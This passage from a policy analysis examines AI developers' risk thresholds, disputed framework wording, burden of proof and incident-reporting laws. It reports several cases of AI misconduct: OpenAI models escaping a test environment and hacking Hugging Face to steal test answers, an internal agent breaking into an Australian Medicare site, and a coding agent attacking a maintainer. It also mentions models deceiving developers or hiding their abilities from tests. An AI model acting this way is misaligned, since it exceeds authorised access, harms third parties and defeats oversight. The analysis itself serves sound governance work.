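*Risk reports*, due every three to six months, describe what Anthropic's models can do, how the company protects against misuse, and how much danger remains. They also cover some models that only its staff use. Anthropic published the first report with the new policy. In the section on automated research, it concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published a second version to cover changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

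The August report was less reassuring. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in important settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary. It also revised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons because of the filters that had been off. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, since its best tests had become too easy for the models. These admissions are some evidence for Karnofsky's view that people report risk more candidly when little depends on the result.

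Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the changes to the policy since February. There had been four new versions by July:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Defined the automated-research threshold more clearly, and confirmed that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews, and required its approval of the reviewers |
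| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the automated-research threshold again, required the company to disclose redactions, and limited who must see the unredacted report |

Some of these changes strengthened oversight. The trust could now order an outside review of any risk report, though Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. But Version 3.4 weakened oversight inside the company by requiring only that at least 200 employees see the full report, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance did.

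### The threshold that Anthropic declared met

The automated-research threshold, which Anthropic had changed twice in three months, was the next to matter. Under version 3.4, models meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. They also meet it if the pace of progress doubles, AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally improves ninefold in a year, it would improve 81-fold instead.

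The July revision narrowed this second route. Anthropic excluded cases where AI tools make research much faster but other sources of progress decline, leaving the overall pace unchanged, because it wanted to detect self-reinforcing progress. The company admits that this has been hard to turn into a measurable test.

In August Anthropic publicly estimated that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had told METR in the private version of the report that exceeding a factor of two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's own indicators. The published wording was therefore on the reassuring side, even though Anthropic no longer risked a pause under its policy. A company can have other motives for such wording, such as hiding its rate of progress from competitors.

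Outside scrutiny increased in the autumn. On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In October Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. METR published its findings on 5 November, after about 11 weeks with internal data and staff interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI.

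METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Readers could not easily check either view. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The next day, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

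On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's website. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The policy allows decisions based on expectations, which avoids the fault of the bank capital trigger, where the indicator moved only after the damage. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts, because the company did not say which models it had in mind or how much it expected progress to speed up.

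Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to completing its security research projects, keeping central records of all important AI development, using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and testing systematically whether Claude behaves as intended. It must also publish its progress and have at least one independent party review it. A delay is required only in the limited circumstances involving competitors. In November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

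The old policy had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Karnofsky believed that crossing it would have forced the company to pause or slow down. The declaration came within nine months after the company removed that consequence. The formula T + kD predicts this when D falls, but the same thing would happen if the models had become much better at research. The prospectus may also have mattered, since investors can sue a company that hides an important risk when it sells them shares.

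## What do vague or disputed thresholds do to a commitment?

In November 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had met its automated-research threshold. Disagreements like this can come from four different faults, which need different repairs:

- *Loose wording*: the threshold rests on a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", where *uplift* is the extra help a model gives to an attacker, and people can reasonably read the phrase in different ways.
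- *Weak tests*: people agree on what the words mean, but no available test can show whether a model has crossed the line.
- *An unknown danger point*: the words are exact and the tests work, but nobody knows whether serious harm becomes likely at that value or somewhere else.
- *No agreed judge*: people disagree about whether the model has crossed the line, and nobody has the authority to settle it.

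A precise number cures only the first. New York's 3% rule was exact, and the city and the state still reported different positivity rates.

### Words without numbers

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the cybersecurity thresholds of companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. Many use undefined words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant". Most treat danger as either present or absent, although risk managers in other fields usually work with probabilities. Some don't specify whether the model's user is a novice or an expert, which can change whether a model meets the threshold.

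The review identifies the few thresholds that contain something measurable, but it doesn't score the frameworks. The table compares three of these thresholds with two that have no number.

| Developer | Measurable part of the cyber threshold | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | The model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws at least tenfold | How to measure the cost with and without the model |
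| Meta | The model finds flaws that would take expert teams a month or more on average | How much cheaper than black-market services counts as "significantly less" |
| OpenAI, 2023 draft | The model more than doubles an operator's productivity on key tasks | OpenAI later removed this measure, for unknown reasons |
| OpenAI, current "High" level | None | Which targets are "reasonably hardened" |
| Amazon | None | What counts as "material uplift" |

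Under many frameworks, developers also assess how much a new model adds to what existing AI models can already do. Suppose each new model gives attackers 1.3 times as much help as the one before. A developer might decide every time that the increase is not significant, yet after five models attackers would have about 3.7 times as much help as at the start. Jackson and colleagues warn that such comparisons can gradually normalise intolerable risks. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biology threshold by comparing every model with the tools of 2021.

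*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that "meaningful uplift" points to a real concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. It also treats *benchmarks* (standard sets of test questions or tasks) as evidence that a model has a capability, not as a measure of how likely anyone is to do harm with it. A developer could therefore replace every vague term with a benchmark score and still not know how dangerous its model is.

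### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic ran into this problem in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

The obvious next step is to test novices in a laboratory. Anthropic supported one such trial, which it didn't name, and found the results ambiguous too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest published trial of this kind, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters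 against dangerous biology switched off.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial is not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

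The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Nine successes are too few to offer much reassurance. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

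Other results suggested that AI helped somewhat. People with AI were more likely to grow cells successfully (69% against 55%), a difference of borderline statistical significance. They also got further, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to spot the mistakes.

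*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks, where AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. A developer that relied on such tests would have overestimated how much its model helped in a real laboratory, at least in 2025.

The time these studies take makes the ambiguity worse. Hong and colleagues finished the trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, by which time developers had released stronger models. They caution against using their result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. Anthropic also complains that more powerful models are available by the time such a study is complete. A larger trial would give a clearer answer, but few people would probably still be using the model it tested.

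### Who has to prove what

When a result is ambiguous, whether anyone acts on it depends on the burden of proof. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Their 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

Suppose a policy requires safeguards once AI doubles a novice's chance of success. The same experiment then leads to opposite actions depending on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that its model is below the threshold, it fails because the interval extends above 2, and it must add the safeguards. If somebody else has to show that the model is above the threshold, they fail because most of the interval lies below 2, and no safeguards are required.

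More generally, suppose the interval runs from a to b and the threshold is T. A developer that must prove safety acts whenever b > T, while one that waits for proof of danger acts only when a > T. The two rules agree only if the whole interval lies on one side of T. Better tests narrow the interval, so the burden of proof matters most when tests are poor.

The cost-loss rule suggests a middle course, which is to act on the probability. If the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve, the trial leaves roughly a one-in-eight chance that AI more than doubles success. Safeguards would be worth having if they cost less than about an eighth of the harm they would prevent if AI did have that effect. This is only a rough illustration, because succeeding at a laboratory task is far from producing a working weapon.

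The burden of proof also affects how hard a developer tries to find out whether its system is dangerous. If others must prove danger, the developer benefits from weak tests, because an unclear result has no consequences for it. A developer that must prove safety has a reason to pay for a good test, which can release it from expensive safeguards.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 filters without proof that they were needed. But it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and the ambiguity was a bigger obstacle to that. A company can take precautions because of its own doubts, but those doubts are a weak argument for asking a rival to do the same. Anthropic gave this as one of the reasons for its February 2026 revision.

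### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A threshold can be clear and easy to test and still be in the wrong place. Jackson and colleagues note that there are no widely agreed criteria for when an AI risk becomes intolerable. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation on climate change, where countries might together cross a tipping point whose position nobody knows.

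*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports on a game that students played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

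When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. If each player gives 15 chips, anyone who holds one back saves €1 but loses €15, so a player who trusts the others has good reason to contribute. Making the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference.

Cooperation broke down when the threshold was uncertain and could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Players still proposed ambitious targets but contributed far less, typically so little that the group was certain to lose. Once total contributions are within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes the chip, who also gets 5 cents back, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the group would gain if everyone contributed more, but each player does better by leaving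 it to the others.

How much uncertainty is too much depends on the width of the range. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, a player gains from contributing another €1 chip only when

15/w + 0.05 > 1,

which means that w must be below about 16. With a range of 10 chips, the extra chip is worth €1.55 to the player who gives it. With a range of 20, it is worth only €0.80.

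In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested different levels of uncertainty about where the threshold lay. Groups often avoided the disaster when the uncertainty was small but almost always failed when it was large, and behaviour changed sharply at a point in between. Reducing the uncertainty therefore did little good unless it fell below that point.

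AI developers could face the same incentive as the players in this game. A company that delays its model bears the whole loss, while the added safety benefits everyone, and the less certain the danger point is, the less any single delay seems to matter. But the game is weak evidence about how often real companies or governments would fail to cooperate. The players were students who played once, all in the same position, with a few euros at stake. Cooperation could be easier among leading AI developers because there are only a handful of them, they deal with each other for years, and governments can punish them. But it could also be harder because AI companies earn money by getting ahead of each other, which no player in the game could do.

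The dangers also add up differently. In the game, only the total mattered, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one. But if a single careless developer can release a model that helps people make weapons, the others' caution doesn't make up for it. The players also knew the exact range in which the threshold lay and that every value in it was equally likely, whereas AI researchers disagree about the range.

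A written threshold can remove part of this uncertainty. Developers may not know where the danger begins, but they can agree on a line and on a penalty for crossing it. The penalty then has to motivate developers as the certain loss of €15 motivated players in the game, but voluntary frameworks don't include a penalty.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The clearest public dispute over the wording of a framework began in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity because the company could not rule that level out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also describes safeguards against *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. These safeguards apply when the company uses a model heavily for its own work.

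The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High rating triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied.

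OpenAI's defence depended on a second condition. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, the company said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and promised to make the condition explicit in a later version of the framework.

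Others read the framework differently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in this model, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, which is closer to the Midas Project's reading.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the second condition was hard to test. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy as a research category, a category for which it was still developing evaluations. In the system card, OpenAI admits that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, whose results its internal experts then confirmed. Some evidence in the card points the other way. OpenAI's testers thought the model's results suggested better autonomy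 over long tasks, and US government testers saw it still making progress after tens of hours of work.

OpenAI placed the burden of proof differently in two parts of the same document. It added safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out High cyber capability. It left out the misalignment safeguards because it had no proof of long-range autonomy, even though it could not confidently rule that out either. If it had applied the first standard to both questions, it would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading of the clause.

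OpenAI did have some protection in place. For five months it had monitored how its staff used its coding models, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this would not be enough to show that it had the risks of internal use under control.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed, so the dispute over the wording stayed open. OpenAI had written the clause, interpreted it, run the tests and judged the results.

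### The same argument at the next level

The question arose again in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which made it hard to repeat the defence about autonomy made in February.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked whether the models had reached the framework's top level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition. So did Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, but he pointed out a possible loophole. One route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack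 may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI didn't answer directly but promised a technical report.

On that reading, a model could break into another company without help and still fall below the threshold because the flaws it used were not serious enough. The phrase may have been meant to describe a very capable attacker, but a developer can also treat it as an extra condition and find it unmet. A definition that requires every condition to be met at once, like the one in the World Bank's pandemic insurance, can only delay the response.

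Two weeks later OpenAI was more cautious about a different model, Astra. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and that it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work with tools. On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. Because it had acted while still unsure, the safeguards began 25 days earlier than if it had waited for that conclusion.

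### Earlier lines and smaller steps

A buffer reduces the damage from an error in the test. But the buffer's edge is also a threshold, so people can dispute it too. A wide buffer is burdensome, and a narrow one is safe only if developers can measure how far a model is from danger, which Anthropic could not do.

A developer can lower the stakes of each decision by responding in steps, for example by adding monitoring at one level, restricting access at the next and pausing only at the last. A small step imposes a small burden (D in the earlier formula, T + kD), so the staff who judge the evidence have less reason to skew their estimate. But the developer then has more thresholds to define and test, and it can take the easy steps and put off the hard ones.

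Thresholds also need enough time between them to act. Many failing banks skipped the first capital threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out that another model was Critical. A safeguard that takes a year to build would not have been ready if work had started at the first threshold.

### Combining several tests

A developer can also use several indicators, so that one bad test doesn't determine the result. The effect depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose each of three tests misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent.

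| Rule for acting | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of flagging a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test is positive | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| At least two are positive | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three are positive | 65.7% | 0.1% |

OpenAI used the strictest of these rules for cybersecurity. To be treated as High, a model had to reach the required score on each of three tests, which covered difficult hacking puzzles, known types of website flaw and attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, so OpenAI did not treat it as High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests and completed 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But it solved none of the challenges in another test, run by the security company Irregular. If the rule had required a positive result from every available test, GPT-5.3-Codex would not have received the extra safeguards.

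Errors in real tests are rarely independent. If a model hides its abilities, or testers fail to draw them out, all of the tests may miss the danger. Jackson and colleagues propose combining the evidence in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked probabilities that shows how each test result should change the overall estimate of risk. This would replace the yes-or-no threshold with a probability that a cost-loss rule could use. But someone has to supply the probabilities, often by asking experts to guess, and the work grows quickly. According to the workshop paper, a network with five quantities has 10 pairs whose relationship might matter, while one with ten has 45. A developer that disliked the result would also have many more assumptions to dispute.

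### An outside referee

None of these methods settles who decides. An outside referee could rule on the evidence, the meaning of the words, or both. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was mostly about meaning, which a referee could have ruled on with little technical access. OpenAI could have asked for a ruling before the release, much as companies ask some tax authorities how a law will apply to a planned transaction. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them first.

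Ruling on the evidence takes much more work. METR needed weeks of inside access to Anthropic, and the public still could not easily check its conclusions. A referee also has to be independent of the developer that grants the access and technically skilled enough to challenge it, and few organisations are both. When the referee is uncertain too, as METR was, its main contribution may be to say openly that the matter is unresolved.

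A rule from contract law offers an easier way to deal with loose wording. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A developer could likewise promise to follow the more demanding reading of any unclear clause in its framework until it publishes a correction. It would then gain nothing by leaving a clause vague. However, it would sometimes have to add a safeguard it never meant to promise, and its lawyers might respond by making the next framework shorter.

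### Acting when the tests are inconclusive

The most direct way to deal with weak tests is to set a default action. Under such a plan, a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability by a certain date acts as if the model has it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used filters and monitoring on this basis.

The response to Astra and the Hugging Face attack shows how much a stronger commitment can delay work. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many tasks involving Astra were waiting for more secure systems. Both events contributed to these delays, so it is hard to say how much the threshold alone caused.

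As models improve, they will pass more of the easy tests, and "we cannot rule it out" will become true of almost every new model. A default that calls for filters can stay in place, because filters will become standard. A default that calls for a pause would stop development until a better test exists, which a company with strong rivals is unlikely to accept. The company might instead start treating unclear results as reassuring. A default action therefore needs a rule stating what evidence would lift it, such as a laboratory trial of a given size, and a limit on how long the developer can wait before choosing a response.

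### The case for leaving room

Developers deliberately leave some thresholds vague, and there are good arguments for doing so. They write thresholds before they have seen the models that will reach them. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when its models mostly answered messages, and by 2026 they could browse the web and carry out long tasks on their own. An exact threshold from 2023 might have named a test that every model now passes, or missed the danger. Developers may also be tempted to aim just below an exact score.

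Legal penalties strengthen the incentive to stay vague. If a state fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, a careful lawyer will prefer a vague word like "meaningful" to a measurable one like "tenfold". A company can also set non-binding goals, like those in Anthropic's roadmap, that are more ambitious than what it could safely promise. Non-binding goals make sense for research projects, where a missed target does limited harm. The case for them is weaker for the decision to release a model, where the company has the most to gain from interpreting its own commitments generously.

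The law often uses vague standards. Drivers must take "reasonable care", and no statute lists everything this requires. The standard works because judges apply it to one case after another, and people gradually learn from their decisions what it means. AI frameworks use similar language but have no judges to interpret it, so each developer decides its own case and other developers learn little from the decision.

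A framework could keep its flexible wording but specify who interprets a disputed clause, how soon they must decide, which safeguards apply in the meantime, and what reasons the company must publish. Lee County's plan had a precise table of thresholds but let officials wait without giving a reason, and the county evacuated late. A looser threshold with a deadline and a default might have moved people sooner.

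## Do governments have AI triggers that lead to action?

Most of the AI triggers in law so far require only a report, usually after something has gone wrong, and leave open what the government does in response. Governments could supply the deadlines and the outside referee that developers' frameworks lack. They can also take protective steps that no developer can, such as ordering several companies at once to restrict a dangerous kind of model, or telling hospitals to disconnect a vulnerable system.

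### What developers must report

California, New York and the EU each define incidents that AI developers must report, separately from any duty to publish a safety framework. The EU's code of practice adds detail for the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of the reporting deadlines.

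| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline for the report | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model, if actual harm follows; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services collects the reports and publishes an anonymised yearly summary |
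| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as in California | 72 hours | A state office receives the report |
| EU AI Act, for "high-risk" uses such as hiring or medical devices | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, less for the worst cases | The developer investigates and corrects the fault, and the national regulator takes "appropriate measures" within seven days |
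| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, longer for some other harms | The EU's AI Office receives the report |

Only the EU's rule for high-risk uses sets a deadline for a government to act, and it covers products like hiring software, not frontier models as such. The European Commission may ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but a report doesn't oblige the Commission to do so. Reporting is mandatory, but any protective step that follows is at best advisory.

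*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism. Reporting laws are written on the assumption that whoever receives the report can work out what caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage. But the laws mostly don't specify which part of the government should do this, or with what powers.

Filing a report burdens a developer far less than pausing does, so its staff are under less pressure to find that the threshold has not been met. But the report is useful only if it arrives while someone can still act on it.

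### A break-in that took three months to reach the prime minister

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian health-statistics agency, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files.

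Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following weeks from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, in three stages:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the break-in | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
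| The news reaches the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

(OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so it may have found it somewhat earlier.)

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September. He said that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, but that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

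A legal deadline would have shortened only the middle stage, because such deadlines generally start when the developer learns of an incident. Counting from 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have brought the report forward by two weeks, and New York's 72-hour deadline by nearly four weeks. The first stage would have lasted just as long, because OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs.

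California's law might not have applied anyway. The agent hurt nobody and stole no model, so the law probably covered the incident only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI. Even then, the report would have gone to California, not Australia.

The last delay was the government's own. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The email described a "security vulnerability", and staff spent the next few days confirming that the flaw was real. The Jamuna plan, by contrast, named a team to watch for the trigger and raise the alarm.

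The breach did limited damage and was over before any report could have stopped it. But the flaw stayed open for nearly three months, and anyone else who found it could have used it. A prompt report would still have helped protect the website, because its owner could have closed the flaw much sooner.

Australia responded with a taskforce and a rapid review, and the government accepted the review's 18 recommendations in November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation on mandatory reporting, which is only to "consider" it, with deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. However, the headline of a Reuters story in the Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator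 after OpenAI breach* (2026), describes reporting as mandatory.

According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", and may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The new trigger under discussion would also lead to a report.

### Ten incidents and one set of criteria

Reporting rules can also fail because their definitions leave out the incidents that matter. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote their own criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response and tried them out on ten cases. An assessor works through eight questions in order:

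1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as they often exclude military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its parameters, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the incident is escalated at once, even if nobody has been harmed.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
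5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is the harm on a scale of one to five?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The answers lead to one of three results. *Escalate* means countries need to coordinate a response, *alert* means they should share information or offer help, and *discard* means no international response is needed.

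| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites planted pro-Kremlin material in AI training data | Escalate |
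| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database with 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

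The criteria worked best on the hacking campaign, a single severe event in which AI clearly played a part. They worked less well on slow and widespread harms. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4, which was required for escalation, in any one category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to add these up. Gomez and colleagues say that each reached the required severity when treated as a single large pattern, but they don't fully reconcile this with the lower scores.

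The assessors discarded the school shooting at the first question because AI had not caused the attack. But OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not pass the warning on. Criteria that cover only harm caused by AI will miss cases like this, where the problem is a failure to act on a warning.

The test covered only ten incidents, and the people who designed the criteria also applied them. Nobody had independently established which incidents deserved an international response. The team didn't test the incidents against the laws, so the results don't show how many SB 53 or the AI Act would have caught.

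### Four ways for a rule to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues then used the ten cases to look for weaknesses in the laws, and found four.

Most of the legal triggers require harm that has already happened. The only clear exception Gomez and colleagues found is California's clause on models that deceive their developers. Triggers that require harm depend on information the developer may never have. If a thief copies a model's parameters, the developer may know about the theft within hours, but any attack that follows will take place somewhere the developer can't see.

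Their alternative follows the *always-notify list* in the WHO's international health rules. A government must notify the WHO of even one human case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza. The third question in their criteria is the AI equivalent.

A second weakness is that the laws judge incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, so a rule that looked at each one separately would never trigger. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, addresses this by requiring firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause.

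Some thresholds are also hard to use. To tell whether it has breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a developer first has to identify all those obligations and decide what would breach each one. California's definition of a catastrophe is much clearer: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. But it leaves out a great deal. A cyberattack that did documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both limits.

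DORA's thresholds lie in between. An incident can meet one by affecting more than 10% of a firm's users or 100,000 clients, lasting more than 24 hours, reaching at least two EU countries or costing more than €100,000. A bank can check most of these within a day.

The fourth weakness is that triggers based on incidents don't suit continuous harms. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental illness such as psychosis or mania. If this counts as an incident, the trigger is always met and soon becomes useless as a warning, but otherwise no law will require anyone to respond.

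Banks have a similar problem with fraud, which never stops. They set a tolerance for losses and escalate when losses exceed it. An AI rule could require a response if the share of affected users rose from 0.07% to 0.10% and stayed there for a month. Companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI measures signs of mental illness, while Anthropic measures how often conversations could undermine a user's independence, and nobody can combine the two. Each company in effect chooses its own baseline until a regulator sets one.

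These repairs would make triggers more sensitive, but the triggers would still depend on somebody seeing the incident. Usually only the developer can see it, and the developer has the least to gain from reporting it. Sometimes even the developer can't see it. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any AI company's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists had to uncover them.

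DORA's thresholds and the WHO's list also determine only when someone must be notified, and leave most of the response to others. AI has few equivalents of the vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared swine flu a pandemic.

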